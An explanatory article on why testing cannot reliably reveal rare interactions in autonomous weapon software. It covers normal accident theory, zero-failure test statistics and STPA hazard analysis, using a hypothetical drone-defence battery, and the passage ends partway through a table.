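# Why testing cannot reveal rare interactions in complex weapon software

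## Background: how working components combine into an accident

Modern weapons depend on software that connects sensors, radios, stored data, programs that identify what the sensors pick up, and the controls that fire. Such a weapon can fail even when each part does what its designers intended. The cause is then a rare interaction, an uncommon combination of conditions or component states that are each acceptable alone but together make the system behave unsafely. Armed forces test weapons before fielding them partly to find such combinations, but there are too many possible combinations to test them all. Thirty conditions that can each be present or absent give more than a billion combinations, and a real weapon has far more than thirty conditions. Engineers call the set of all possible combinations of a system's variables its state space.

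A fault is a defect in the software or design. A failure is the wrong behaviour the fault causes when something triggers it. If the trigger is a rare combination of conditions, the fault can sit in a weapon for years without causing a failure. A run of tests without a failure may therefore mean that the weapon has no such fault, or only that no test supplied the trigger.

### Perrow's theory of normal accidents

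The sociologist Charles Perrow gave the best-known account of accidents that arise in this way in *Normal Accidents* (1984, updated edition 1999). His theory grew out of the 1979 partial meltdown of a reactor at Three Mile Island, a nuclear power plant in Pennsylvania. Four things went wrong there. Perrow points out in the encyclopedia entry *Accidents, Normal* that three of the four had happened before, and that the operators could easily have handled any one of them alone. Together they produced instrument readings that were correct but misleading. The operators followed their training, which made matters worse, and more than half the core melted.

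Perrow traced such accidents to two properties of a system. One is interactive complexity, meaning that the parts can affect one another in unplanned ways that operators cannot easily see or understand. In an example from Perrow's book, the tanker Dauntless Colocotronis grazed a sunken wreck in the Mississippi, and oil seeped through the gash into the pump room beside the tank. The oil then leaked past the packing around a shaft into the hot engine room, where it evaporated and exploded. No designer had connected the cargo tank to the engines, but they were close enough for oil from one to reach the other. Perrow also blamed shared components, feedback loops, and instruments that show a component's state only indirectly.

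The other property is tight coupling, in which one event follows another too fast, or too rigidly, for people to step in. A university is complex but loosely coupled, since it can find a substitute for an absent teacher. A dam is tightly coupled, but the way it fails is easy to understand. A system with both properties is dangerous because people have little chance to improvise, so designers must build in spare capacity and fallbacks beforehand, yet complexity produces events that nobody foresaw.

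Perrow argues that designers cannot list the interactions beforehand partly because they work from a plan of the connections they intend. The tanker's leak followed a path that was not in any plan. Other connections are intentional but so seldom active that people forget them. Safeguards add more connections. Perrow cites E. W. Hagen, an editor of the journal *Nuclear Safety*, who argued that the duplicate components engineers install to guard against shared failures had become the main source of those failures.

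Downer (2010) explains in *Anatomy of a Disaster* that the odds against any particular coincidence of small errors may be a billion to one, so an engineer would reasonably ignore it. But a system with millions of interacting parts has billions of possible coincidences. Suppose there are a billion, independent of one another, each with a one-in-a-billion chance of arising in a given year. The expected number is then one a year, and the chance of at least one in any year is about 63 per cent. Downer adds that the same accident will hardly ever happen twice, so engineers learn little from it that would prevent the next. In this example, repairing the cause of one accident removes a billionth of the risk.

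Equal odds are unrealistic because real combinations range from fairly common to nearly impossible. Testing tends to find the common ones, so it can lower the risk considerably and still leave many combinations that are each too rare to show up.

### Autonomous weapons

Perrow's encyclopedia entry lists weapon systems among those his theory covers, and software failures among the newer risks. It also describes how Scott Sagan used the theory in 1993 to study accidents and near misses in the organisations that run US nuclear defences. The theory also covers reactors and tankers, but it does not obviously apply to all software. According to a 1985 review of *Normal Accidents* in the *Columbia Journal of Environmental Law*, Perrow regarded computer programs as linear, the opposite of complex, because they run in a predetermined order. That description fits one program on one processor, but not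 a weapon in which several programs exchange messages while the weather, the enemy and friendly forces all change their inputs.

In *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* (2016), Paul Scharre, then at the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, extended the argument to autonomous weapon systems. US policy defines these as weapons that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. Scharre grants that such a weapon may behave predictably and safely under most conditions, but testers cannot check it under all of them, so its operators do not know exactly where safe behaviour ends. According to a 2015 report he quotes from the office of the US Air Force's chief scientist, autonomous software has too many states, and combinations of states, for anyone to test each one. Scharre's simplest example is the F-22 fighter, whose computers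 shut down when the aircraft first crossed the International Date Line. Everyone knew the line existed, but no test had revealed how crossing it would affect the computers.

The speed of engagements makes weapon systems tightly coupled. At Three Mile Island, the first cascade of failures and automatic responses took 13 seconds. The operators took eight minutes to discover that one valve was wrongly closed, and two hours and 20 minutes to discover that another had stuck open. A person supervising a weapon that fires within seconds does not have that much time. Scharre therefore values the human operator mainly for the ability to stop a second and third wrongful engagement, and less as a guarantee against the first.

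Three features of military use make the problem worse than it is in a power plant. Identical copies of a weapon carry identical faults, so many can fail in the same way at once, whereas thousands of soldiers are very unlikely to all make the same mistake. Large deployments also give a rare event more chances to occur. The Patriot air-defence batteries in Iraq in 2003, for example, may have observed friendly aircraft millions of times. Finally, an enemy will deliberately look for combinations that make the weapon fail, so a combination that almost never arises by chance on a test range may arise often once an opponent has found it.

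Scharre concludes that better testing makes failures less likely but cannot eliminate them. The argument supports that conclusion well, but it helps testers much less in judging how large the remaining risk is. Scharre acknowledges this, writing that designers often cannot accurately predict the rate of such accidents in advance.

### Objections to the theory

Andrew Hopkins, one of Perrow's sharpest critics, objects in *The limits of normal accident theory* that the theory applies to very few accidents, that its concepts are too ill-defined to show which ones, and that policymakers can do little with it. Perrow concedes that the number is small. He says Bhopal, Chernobyl and the loss of the space shuttle Challenger were not normal accidents, because people had made large and avoidable mistakes. Downer replies that a theory of a small class of accidents is still worth having if other methods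 cannot prevent them. The reply seems fair, but it does not answer the complaint about vague concepts, because one has to recognise the class in order to use the theory.

A deeper worry about normal accident theory is that no evidence could count against it. Silvast and Kelman (2013), in *Is the Normal Accidents perspective falsifiable?*, give two reasons. Decades without an accident do not refute the theory, since one may still happen tomorrow, and whether an event counts as a normal accident depends on where the analyst draws the system's boundary. They still want designers and operators to learn the theory because, they argue, societies keep building as though it were false.

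The charge applies more to the claim that accidents are inevitable than to the claim that complex, tightly coupled systems have more of them. Researchers can test the second claim, and Perrow cites a 1999 study by Wolf and Berniker that measured complexity and coupling in chemical plants and supported the theory. Perrow also drew a lesson against the theory from the year 2000 date change, when many computer systems failed but the failures stayed isolated. He took this as evidence that the world was less tightly coupled than many people had thought.

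Engineers have objected to Perrow's pessimism. Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011), in *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, argue that Perrow considered only one engineering remedy, adding backups, and that designers can instead simplify a system or separate its parts. They add that designers don't need to foresee every path to an accident, just as a shipbuilder can provide lifeboats without predicting each way a ship might sink. Leveson's own alternative treats safety as a problem of controlling how parts interact.

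Their paper also corrects Perrow in a footnote. He wrote about failures that interact, but parts that have not failed can interact unsafely too. This is important for software because a program does not wear out or stick like a valve, but keeps following its instructions even when circumstances make them wrong.

Haavik (2021), in *Debates and politics in safety science*, finds that the core arguments between Perrow's followers and researchers who study "high reliability" organisations, which run hazardous operations with few accidents, have barely changed in years.

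For a weapon tester, the most serious gap in Perrow's account is that it gives no frequency for accidents. He wrote that "normal" was "not a statement of frequency", and compared accidents with death, which is normal although each person dies only once. A tester needs to know whether to expect the accident once in a hundred uses or once in ten million. Testers can, however, calculate how rare an interaction must be before feasible testing misses it, without deciding whether accidents are inevitable. The calculation requires a number of trials, a failure rate that matters, and an assumption about how closely the trials resemble real use.

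### A worked example: a battery against drones

The numerical examples from here on use a hypothetical weapon, a ground battery that defends a site against drones. It has six parts, counting the person who supervises it.

| Part | What it does |
|---|---|
| Radar | Detects flying objects and follows each one as a "track" |
| Learned image classifier | Labels the type of object in a camera picture, using patterns learned from example pictures |
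| Friend-or-foe interrogator | Sends a coded radio query, which friendly aircraft answer automatically |
| Data link | Brings in information from other units, including a list of friendly flights |
| Engagement controller | Combines all of this, chooses targets and fires |
| Supervising operator | Watches the display and can stop an engagement |

A wrongful engagement occurs when the battery fires on a friendly or civilian aircraft. The requirement is fewer than one wrongful engagement in 10,000 encounters. In each encounter, the battery tracks one approaching aircraft and then either fires on it or lets it pass. The budget allows 60 live trials, each staging one encounter with the real equipment.

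Suppose the interrogator misreads every reply that contains the digit 7. This is a component fault, and an engineer can find it by testing the interrogator alone on a workbench. In an interaction fault, each part follows its own specification, but the parts don't work correctly together. For example, the radar might give heights above sea level while the list of friendly flights gives heights above the ground. The controller holds fire on any track whose position matches a listed flight and whose height agrees to within 150 metres. The discrepancy makes no difference at a coastal test range 20 metres above the sea, but on a plateau at 600 metres, the heights differ by 600 metres and no friendly flight matches its track.

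Even on the plateau, the controller holds fire as long as the interrogator receives a valid reply. Then a friendly drone banks, and its wing blocks its aerial for a few seconds, so the interrogator receives no reply. Missing replies are also routine, and on the coast the controller would still have identified the drone from the flight list. On the plateau the drone has neither a reply nor a match on the list, so the controller cannot identify it as friendly.

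*Perrow's 'System Accidents'*, a short commentary with an aviation example, observes that the interface between two parts can itself count as a part, so this could still be called a component fault. Treating the interface as a part helps when engineers know it exists, because they can then write a specification for it, such as requiring every message to use the same height reference. It doesn't help with a connection that nobody has noticed, like the one between the tanker's cargo and its engine room.

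The same fault shows why testers distinguish verification from validation. Verification checks that a system meets its specification, and both the radar and the data link would pass. Validation checks that the system does what its users need, which includes not shooting down their own drones. Developmental testing checks whether a system meets its design requirements, while operational testing checks whether typical troops can use it effectively in realistic conditions. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (September 2025) advises mainly government test teams independent of the developer on the early and developmental testing of military systems that act physically on their own. Unlike Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomy in weapons, it is not binding. It places contractor tests before developmental tests, and further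 testing after the weapon has entered service. One difficulty it lists is "black box" components, whose performance is unknown in any untested scenario.

Developmental trials confined to the coastal range would never reveal the height fault, but operational trials at a mixture of sites might. Suppose that one encounter in ten takes place on high ground and, independently, one in 200 involves a friendly drone whose reply goes missing. The combination then arises once in 2,000 encounters. If the operator has no time to intervene, that is five times the rate the requirement allows. Yet 60 trials that sampled these conditions in their true proportions would have about a 97 per cent chance of never including the combination.

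## How much failure-free testing a safety claim needs

Testers can work out how many trials the battery needs without knowing about the height fault. The calculation uses only a failure rate, so it also covers faults that nobody has imagined.

### The zero-failure formula

Let p be the probability that an encounter ends in a wrongful engagement. One trial passes with probability 1 − p, and n independent trials all pass with probability (1 − p)^n. Suppose the testers will accept a 5 per cent risk of passing a battery whose failure rate is p. They then need enough trials to bring (1 − p)^n down to 0.05. Taking logarithms gives

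n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p)

When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, and ln(0.05) is about −3, so n is close to 3/p. For the battery's limit of one in 10,000, the formula gives 29,956 trials with no wrongful engagement, or about 30,000. The budget allows 60 trials, and at ten trials a day the full test would take more than eight years.

The formula also gives the highest failure rate that testers cannot rule out after a given number of clean trials. For the 60 trials in the budget, that rate is 1 − 0.05^(1/60), or 4.9 per cent, so the tests would show only that the battery fires on friendly or civilian aircraft in fewer than about one encounter in 20. A battery that did so once in 100 encounters, a hundred times the limit, would still have a 55 per cent chance of passing all 60 trials.

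Engineers say that such a test supports a claim "with 95 per cent confidence", meaning that a battery at or above the stated failure rate would pass at most one time in 20. People easily mistake this figure for the chance that a battery which has passed meets the requirement, but that chance depends partly on how good the battery was likely to be before the test. *Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software* (Ladkin and Littlewood, 2015) tabulates the failure-free trials needed for several targets. For a failure rate of one in 10,000, it gives 30,000 trials at 95 per cent confidence and 46,000 at 99 per cent.

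The test can also reject weapons that meet the requirement. A battery with a true rate of one wrongful engagement in 20,000 trials, half the permitted rate, would have about a 78 per cent chance of at least one in 30,000 trials. To have a 90 per cent chance of passing, it would need a rate of about one in 280,000. Testers can allow one failure, but they then need about 47,000 trials for the same confidence.

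Testing software under harsher conditions does not reduce the amount of testing needed. An engineer who loads a bridge with twice its working weight learns something about every lighter load. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) explains that this reasoning does not apply to software, which fails because of specific, unobvious combinations of events rather than too much of some identifiable stress. For example, an air-defence battery that copes with 50 drones at once may still mishandle one drone on a plateau.

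### What the formula assumes

The formula multiplies probabilities, so the trials must be independent. Sixty encounters on one afternoon, with the same crew and weather, reveal little about other crews and other weather. Trials can also depend on each other if the software carries data from one to the next. Ladkin and Littlewood want evidence that the software starts each run from a known state, or that nothing left over from earlier runs affects the result. It is not clear that a battery that runs for days and keeps earlier tracks in memory meets either condition.

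Conditions must also occur in the trials as often as they will in real use. If the testers somehow completed all 30,000 trials on the coastal range, the battery would pass, yet on the plateau it could still fire on a friendly drone in one encounter in 200, which is 50 times the limit.

Ladkin and Littlewood insist that the distribution of inputs in future use must be identical to the one in the operating record, not just similar. They describe software with a hidden maintenance mode that a particular combination of inputs switches on. The operating records contain no such combination because the developer does not regard maintenance as ordinary use. If a new customer's equipment occasionally produces it, the software fails in a way that nobody would expect from the records. They also report that a developer assured assessors that a program did not depend on GPS, but the program soon stopped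 working properly when the assessors switched on a GPS jammer. An identical distribution is a strict requirement for any product, and it may be impossible to meet for a weapon because an enemy chooses some of the inputs.

The number of clean trials needed also depends on the test oracle, the means of judging whether the system behaved correctly in a trial. If observers recognise only half of the wrongful engagements, the number doubles to 60,000. An attentive operator can also hide failures. When the operator stops the battery from firing on a friendly drone, the trial ends safely, and the testers must decide beforehand whether to count such a trial as a failure.

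Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2011) observe that engineers can rarely gather enough evidence to remove all doubt about a reliability claim. Doubt about the assumptions behind a test limits how confident testers can be in the result, and more trials of the same kind cannot raise that limit. Suppose the testers think there is a one in five chance that the test range differs from real deployments in some way that matters. If they cautiously assume that the battery fails the requirement in that case, they can never be more than 80 per cent sure that it meets the requirement, whether they run 30,000 trials or 30 million.

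Finally, the formula assumes that the software does not change during testing. Most testing programmes violate this assumption by design, because they are partly meant to find and remove faults.

### Failure rates near one in a billion

One in 10,000 is a lax limit by the standards of civil aviation, which usually requires the probability of catastrophic failure to be below one in a billion per flight hour. Littlewood and Strigini note that military systems often have looser safety requirements than similar civil ones. Protection against the enemy tends to call for sophisticated technology rather than the simple, conservative designs that protect against a system's own faults.

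In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), NASA engineers Butler and Finelli calculated how long it would take to test a system to the level of reliability aviation requires. A system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission would fail on average once every ten billion hours. One copy on test would take about 1.14 million years, on average, to produce a single failure. Testing ten thousand copies at once would cut that to 114 years, but Butler and Finelli thought testers could rarely afford more than ten copies.

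Testing usually improves software, and reliability growth models are meant to account for that improvement. Such a model fits a trend to the failures recorded as engineers remove one fault after another, and uses it to predict the reliability of the latest version. Butler and Finelli tried this on data from six programs. In one, the chance of failure on each input fell from 98 per cent with one fault removed to 0.08 per cent with six removed. The points lay roughly along a straight line on a logarithmic scale, and by extending it they calculated that the program would reach the aviation target after 23 repairs. But the last of those 23 faults would take about 340,000 years to appear. For the six programs, the equivalent waits ranged from 45,000 to 680,000 years. Even for a slow system that reads one input a minute and can be tested at 1,000 times its normal speed, the waits were between 19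 and 66 years. All these figures rest on the generous assumption that the trend continues far beyond the data.

Littlewood and Strigini found the same diminishing returns in a much less reliable command-and-control system. After 6,380 seconds of testing and repair, the estimated average time between failures was 289 seconds. It reached 1,054 seconds, less than four times as long, after 74,364 seconds, almost 12 times as much testing.

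Another approach is redundancy, in which three teams write separate versions of a program and the versions vote on each decision. The system then fails only when at least two versions fail together, which would be very rare if failures were independent. Butler and Finelli object that nobody can verify independence at such low rates. In their example, each version fails once in 100,000 hours, so independent versions would fail together about once in three billion hours. If the true joint rate were once in ten million hours, testers could run the system for a century and most likely see no joint failure. The assumption of independence proved inaccurate in experiments on less reliable programs, where joint failures were common enough to count. Knight and Leveson gave a million inputs to 27 versions of one program, and the versions failed together much more often than they would have if their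 failures were independent.

It is easy to make the same mistake with the battery. Suppose the interrogator misses a friendly reply in one encounter in 200, and the data link loses the flight list in one encounter in 200. Multiplying the two gives one in 40,000, well within the limit, but this assumes the failures are independent, and both systems depend on radio. If jamming blocks both in one encounter in 1,000, the battery loses its two main ways of recognising a friend ten times as often as the requirement allows wrongful engagements.

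### Why finding and fixing leaves so many faults

Testing and repair improve a program more and more slowly because faults differ enormously in how often they appear, and the frequent ones are usually found first. As an extreme case, suppose a program contains 10,000 faults, each triggered on average once in ten million hours of running. Together they cause a failure every 1,000 hours on average, so a 1,000-hour test will reveal about one. If engineers repair that fault perfectly, 9,999 remain, and the average time between failures rises from 1,000 hours to 1,000.1. Halving the failure rate would require removing 5,000 faults, which would take about seven million hours of testing, or nearly 800 years.

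A program with a single fault that appears every 1,000 hours would give much the same test result, but one repair would fix it. The engineers cannot tell from one failure which kind of program they have. They still could not tell after another 1,000 hours without a failure, because the program with 9,999 faults has a 37 per cent chance of running that long without failing.

Real programs lie between these extremes. In 1984 E. N. Adams published an analysis of problem reports from large IBM systems, and *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability* (Littlewood, 2000) reproduces the figures. Adams sorted the faults in nine products into eight classes by how long the software would run, on average, before a given fault appeared. The distribution of faults was very similar across the nine products, and the table shows the first. The last column gives the share of all failures that each class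 would cause if nobody repaired anything, calculated by multiplying the number of faults in the class by how often each one appears.

| Average running time before a given fault appears | Share of faults | Share of failures |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 years | 34.2% | 0.7% |
| 1,600 years | 28.8% | 1.7% |
| 500 years | 17.8% | 3.4% |
| 160 years | 10.3% | 6.3% |
| 50 years | 5.0% | 9.6% |
| 16 years | 2.1% | 12.7% |
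| 5 years | 1.2% | 23.1% |
| 19 months | 0.7% | 42.5% |

In these data, fewer than 2 per cent of the faults cause about two thirds of the failures, so early repairs prevent many failures. If this product began with 10,000 faults and engineers removed all except those in the two rarest classes, about 6,300 would be left. Each would cause a failure no more than once in 1,600 years on average, but together they would cause one about every five months of running, and repairing one more fault would hardly change that rate.

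Most of IBM's customers might have tolerated a failure every five months. In a weapon, however, a rare fault can do as much harm as a common one, and even the rarest class of fault may cause a wrongful engagement.

Repairs also weaken the evidence from earlier trials. Those trials tested a different program, and a bad repair can make the new one worse by any amount. In the battery, a programmer might fix the height fault by converting the radar's heights to heights above the ground. Friendly flights would then match the list, but any other routine still written for heights above sea level would receive wrong numbers. To be cautious, Littlewood treats the repaired software as new and counts only the failure-free trials since the last change. If the battery fails on trial 20,000 and its makers repair it, the count returns to zero. The same reasoning applies to an update that only adds a feature.

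Restarting failure-free testing from zero after a change may be too strict when engineers can show that the change affects only one part of the system. Littlewood and Strigini recommend designs that make this easier to show, such as running separate functions on separate hardware. But the argument fails if the parts are connected in a way nobody has noticed. Littlewood and Strigini also cite evidence that some large systems, after many repairs, reach a point where the next repair is as likely to do harm as good.

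### Driverless cars and their mileage

Driverless cars raised the same statistical problem, and their operators have since gathered an amount of evidence that looked out of reach ten years ago. In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Kalra and Paddock of the RAND Corporation used a human benchmark of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. They calculated that driverless cars would need to drive 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95 per cent confidence, that they were no worse than human drivers, as the trade article *The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles* reports. This figure again comes from the zero-failure formula, three divided by the failure rate.

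A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would cover the distance in about 12 and a half years. The same fleet would need about 400 years to drive the 8.8 billion miles required to measure the death rate to within 20 per cent. Paddock told GlobalSpec, an engineering news site, that the most any developer had driven autonomously was about 1.3 million miles. The study concluded that test-driving alone could not provide enough evidence about deaths and injuries.

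The 400-year figure assumed a small fleet. In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a discussion among safety engineers in December 2025, one contributor pointed out that 100,000 cars, each driven an hour a day, 250 days a year, would cover 8.8 billion miles in 14 years.

By the end of June 2026, Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several US cities, had driven 271.3 million miles with nobody at the wheel, almost exactly the RAND distance. The company calculates that its cars had 95 per cent fewer crashes involving serious injury or death than human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas, or about three crashes instead of about 58. Chance cannot plausibly explain a difference of that size. Waymo's figures combine deaths with serious injuries, so they do not complete the RAND test, which concerned deaths alone.

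The miles also come from more than one version of the software. Waymo uses a separate safety review to decide whether each new release is ready, and later uses the crash record to check that process. The record is therefore better evidence about how well the company develops and approves its software than about the newest release. It also covers a limited range of conditions. Quartz (2026) reports analysts' caution that the cars drive only on urban roads the company has already mapped, and Waymo is adding cities and a new type of vehicle.

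Even so, a large enough fleet can partly keep up with its own software changes. Human drivers in Waymo's comparison have 0.21 serious crashes per million miles. The zero-failure formula requires about 14 million miles without a serious crash to show a lower rate. Waymo reported earlier in 2026 that its fleet drives more than 4 million miles a week, so it could test a single release against the human rate in under four weeks of ordinary service. For deaths, the same fleet would need about 16 months on unchanged software.

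Weapons have no comparable source of trials. A taxi does its real job all day, and almost every mile counts as a trial. The drone-defence battery may go months without encountering a hostile drone, and each live trial uses up aircraft, ammunition and time on the range. The battery can track passing friendly aircraft with its weapons locked, and an army can keep building confidence this way after fielding it. But peacetime traffic contains few decoys, little jamming and no enemy looking for a weakness. Combat has all of these, but its conditions change as the enemy learns, and there is often no reliable way to establish afterwards what the battery fired at.

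### What a clean record adds to earlier evidence

The calculations so far leave out everything the testers knew before the first trial. Bayesian statistics includes that knowledge as a prior belief about the failure rate, then revises the belief according to how probable the test results would be at each possible rate.

Littlewood and Strigini begin with an observer who has no idea of the rate and treats all values as equally likely. After t₀ hours without a failure, a rate of λ per hour gets a weight proportional to e^(−λt₀), the chance that such a system would have produced the clean record. Averaging the chance of surviving a further t hours over all these rates gives

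probability of no failure in the next t hours = t₀ / (t₀ + t)

Setting t equal to t₀ gives one half, so however long the system has run without failing, this observer can give only even odds that it will run as long again. The formula for trials is almost the same. After 60 encounters without a failure, the battery has about an even chance of getting through the next 60 and a 0.6 per cent chance of getting through the next 10,000.

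Littlewood and Strigini concede that such complete ignorance is unrealistic, so they also consider an observer with real prior beliefs. In one of their examples, the observer wants to conclude, after 1,000 hours without failure, that a system has a 50 per cent chance of running for a million hours. To do so, the observer must have put that chance at 46 per cent before the test, which means the test raises it by only four percentage points.

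The same reasoning applies to the battery's 60 trials. Suppose the testers think the battery is equally likely to be good, with a failure rate of one in 20,000, or bad, with some higher rate. The table shows how much 60 trials without a failure should change their view.

| Failure rate if the battery is bad | Chance that a bad battery passes 60 trials | Belief that the battery is good, after 60 clean trials |
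|---|---|---|
| 1 in 20 | 5% | 96% |
| 1 in 100 | 55% | 65% |
| 1 in 2,000 | 97% | 51% |

Sixty trials are quite a good test for gross faults but almost worthless against one like the height fault, which causes a failure once in 2,000 trials. Testers who were 50 per cent sure that the software had no such fault would need about 6,500 failure-free trials to become 95 per cent sure.

Stronger prior evidence would reduce the number of trials needed. Littlewood and Strigini consider a development method that has succeeded in all n of its previous uses. For someone who began with no opinion about the method, the chance that it succeeds again is (n + 1)/(n + 2). If the battery's maker has built five earlier models that all met the requirement, the chance that the new one does too is six in seven, or 85.7 per cent. About 2,600 failure-free trials would raise that to 95 per cent. This is less than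 a tenth of the original 30,000, but still 43 times the 60 trials the testers' budget allows. Those 60 trials would raise the chance to 86.0 per cent.

This calculation makes the battery look better than it is. It leaves out failure rates only slightly above the limit, which are much harder to distinguish from acceptable ones. It also assumes that the five earlier models are known to have met the requirement, but showing this would have taken tens of thousands of encounters for each model. The prior evidence must therefore come from something other than a history of short, failure-free tests.

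### Cheap tests for modest targets

The case against quantification is strongest when software must be extremely reliable and trials are expensive, but neither condition applies to some software. In their retrospective *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) complained that people often credited them with a fixed numerical limit on what testing can show, though they had set none. The limit depends on the system and on how much evidence testers can afford to collect.

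The Sizewell B nuclear power station in England is a favourable case for testing. Its protection software shuts the reactor down when something goes wrong, so each trial is a single demand for a shutdown, and testers can simulate many. Littlewood reports that testers ran about 46,000 demands, enough to support a failure rate below one in 10,000 with 99 per cent confidence, which is the same target as the battery's. Protection systems of this kind also suit the mathematics because many return to the same starting state after each demand.

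Ashmore, a researcher at Britain's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, argued in 2014 that testing can support reliability claims for more software than engineers tend to assume. In *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, Ashmore calculates that 4.61 million tests without a failure are enough to show, with 99 per cent confidence, a failure rate of at most one in a million. An automated set-up ran 320 tests a second on each processor core for a control algorithm already in service. At that speed, a single core would complete the 4.61 million tests in about four hours. Some programs have so few possible inputs that testers can try every one. For example, three 8-bit numbers and three yes-or-no flags make about 134 million combinations, which Ashmore estimates a 32-core computer could test within a day.

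Ashmore also explains why a rough number is useful. Suppose an accident happens if one mechanical part fails, which has a probability of one in 100,000, or if a program and its mechanical backup both fail. The backup fails one time in 100. Analysts who treat the program as practically perfect will spend their effort on the single part. But if the evidence supports only one failure in 100 for the program, and the program and backup fail independently, the probability that both fail is one in 10,000, ten times that of the single part failing. Even an estimate accurate only to within a factor of ten would lead analysts to redirect their effort.

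Ashmore's approach would work well for the battery's engagement controller alone. At 320 tests a second, 30,000 tests take about a minute and a half. They could expose a controller that compares heights incorrectly or mishandles a missing reply, provided the inputs resemble real ones and the oracle is right.

The tests would probably not expose the height fault. Engineers would generate the test inputs and the oracle from the controller's specification, which assumes that both heights use the same reference, so the inputs would contain no mismatch. Even if one did, the oracle would mark the decision to fire as correct, because the controller would have followed its specification. Ashmore states that the method does not cover mistaken requirements or interactions between software and people. Ashmore also regards real-time software as a hard case, because demonstrating a failure rate per hour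 would take 4.61 million hours of testing instead of 4.61 million tests.

Simulating the whole battery would let testers cover more of these interactions. Littlewood and Strigini accepted in 2011 that fast, cheap computers had made very long simulated tests feasible, but they warned that the main doubt would then be whether the test equipment and the oracle could be trusted. Until the testers can settle that doubt, they may have excellent evidence that the controller follows its specification, but their 60 live trials still cannot rule out that the battery as a whole fires on the wrong aircraft in one encounter out of 20.

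## Finding dangerous interactions by analysis before testing

The height fault is too rare to show up reliably in 60 trials, but an engineer could find it without testing by comparing the document that defines the radar's messages with the one that defines the flight list. The engineer would first have to know which two of the hundreds of documents to compare. Engineers use hazard analysis to guide this search. Designers can use the findings to change the weapon, and testers can use them to choose which conditions to stage instead of waiting for them to arise by chance.

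### Methods that start from broken parts

Fault tree analysis starts from an accident and works backwards. For the battery, the analysts would write "fires on a friendly aircraft" at the top and put the events that could cause it underneath. They join events with AND if all of them must happen, and with OR if any one is enough. One branch might be "interrogator fails AND data link fails". If the analysts know how likely the bottom events are, and how far they depend on one another, they can calculate the probability of the accident.

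Failure modes and effects analysis, or FMEA, works in the opposite direction. Analysts list each part, each way it can fail, and what each failure would do to the rest of the system. In the battery, they would consider a radar that reports the wrong height, or no height at all. They would probably not consider a radar that reports the right height, as it does on the plateau.

The MIT engineer Nancy Leveson thinks such methods are out of date. In *An Engineering Perspective on Avoiding Inadvertent Nuclear War* (Leveson, 2019), she notes that they are 50 to 75 years old and assume that accidents come from component failures. One of her counterexamples involves US Navy aircraft that were carrying missiles. In a planned test, a pilot aimed at the aircraft in front and tried to fire a dummy missile. Apparently nobody knew that the software would substitute another missile if the chosen one was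 badly placed. An antenna stood between the dummy and the target, so the software fired a live missile instead, even though no component had failed and the pilot had followed instructions.

A fault tree can include an event such as "radar and flight list use different height references", but only if the analyst thinks of it. *A System-Theoretic Hazard Analysis Methodology for a Non-advocate Safety Assessment* (Pereira, Lee and Howard, 2006) objects that the method gives no help in deciding which events belong in the tree. The result depends on the analyst's experience and insight, and an analyst looking for failures will mostly think of failures rather than mismatched references.

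### Accidents as failures of control

Leveson's accident model, STAMP (System-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes), treats safety as a control problem. Every system must obey certain constraints to stay safe, such as "the battery must not fire on friendly aircraft". Controllers, which may be people or programs, enforce these constraints by giving commands and reading feedback. Each controller relies on a process model, its stored picture of whatever it controls. If that model is wrong, a controller that works as intended can give a dangerous command.

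The Mars Polar Lander crashed in this way. *Engineering a Safer and More Secure World* (Leveson, 2019) explains that sensors on its legs produced false signals when the legs unfolded. The software was not supposed to be running yet, but its engineers had started it early to even out the load on the processor. The software recorded the signals as a landing and shut down the engines 40 metres above the surface.

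People have process models too. In 2012 a Tu-204 airliner landed so softly in a crosswind at Moscow that the switches on its wheels did not register its weight, so the software blocked reverse thrust. The pilots assumed that the reversers were deploying as usual and raised engine power to stop sooner, which drove the aircraft forwards until it hit an embankment. An analysis would have to cover the software and the pilots together to find both the pilots' response and the reason for it.

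Leveson's emphasis on design also explains her disagreement with Perrow. In *Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, Leveson, Dulac and colleagues (2009) agree that complex systems are harder to understand and test, and they call Perrow's attention to complexity and coupling an important contribution. But they object to his rating whole industries. He put aircraft and nuclear weapons among the most accident-prone systems, yet airliners rarely crash and no nuclear weapon has detonated by accident. Mining, which he rated lower, has always been dangerous. Perrow admitted that he might have inferred how complex some systems were from how often they had accidents, which would make the argument circular.

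Air traffic control is a better example than the nuclear one, where a record with many near misses may reflect luck. Leveson and colleagues attribute air traffic control's safety to designers who deliberately loosened the coupling, by dividing the sky into sectors and keeping aircraft far enough apart for controllers to correct mistakes. Engineers can therefore choose, within limits, how complex and tightly coupled a system will be. Leveson and colleagues also acknowledge that simpler and more loosely coupled designs are often less efficient. A battery that waits for a second confirmation before firing gives an attacking drone more time to reach its target.

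### The four steps of STPA

System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) is a four-step procedure based on this model. The *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) is the standard guide, and the drone-defence battery illustrates the steps.

The analysts first name the losses they want to prevent and the hazards, which are system states that could lead to those losses. For the battery, the losses are friendly or civilian deaths and damage to the defended site. One hazard is that the battery fires on an aircraft that is not hostile, and another is that it lets an attacker through. The analysts include the second hazard because otherwise a battery that never fired would count as the safest.

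They then draw the control structure, a diagram of who or what commands whom and what information comes back. The table gives a simplified version.

| Controller | Commands | Information it relies on |
|---|---|---|
| Headquarters | Sets the rules for firing | Reports from the battery |
| Supervising operator | Stops an engagement | Display of tracks and their labels |
| Engagement controller | Fires or holds fire | Radar tracks, camera labels, radio replies, list of friendly flights |

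Next, the analysts consider four ways each command could be unsafe. For a "fire" command, they might write the following.

| Kind of unsafe command | Example |
|---|---|
| Not given when needed | The controller holds fire while an attacking drone approaches |
| Given when unsafe | The controller fires on a friendly drone |
| Given at the wrong time or in the wrong order | The controller fires after the operator has stopped the engagement |
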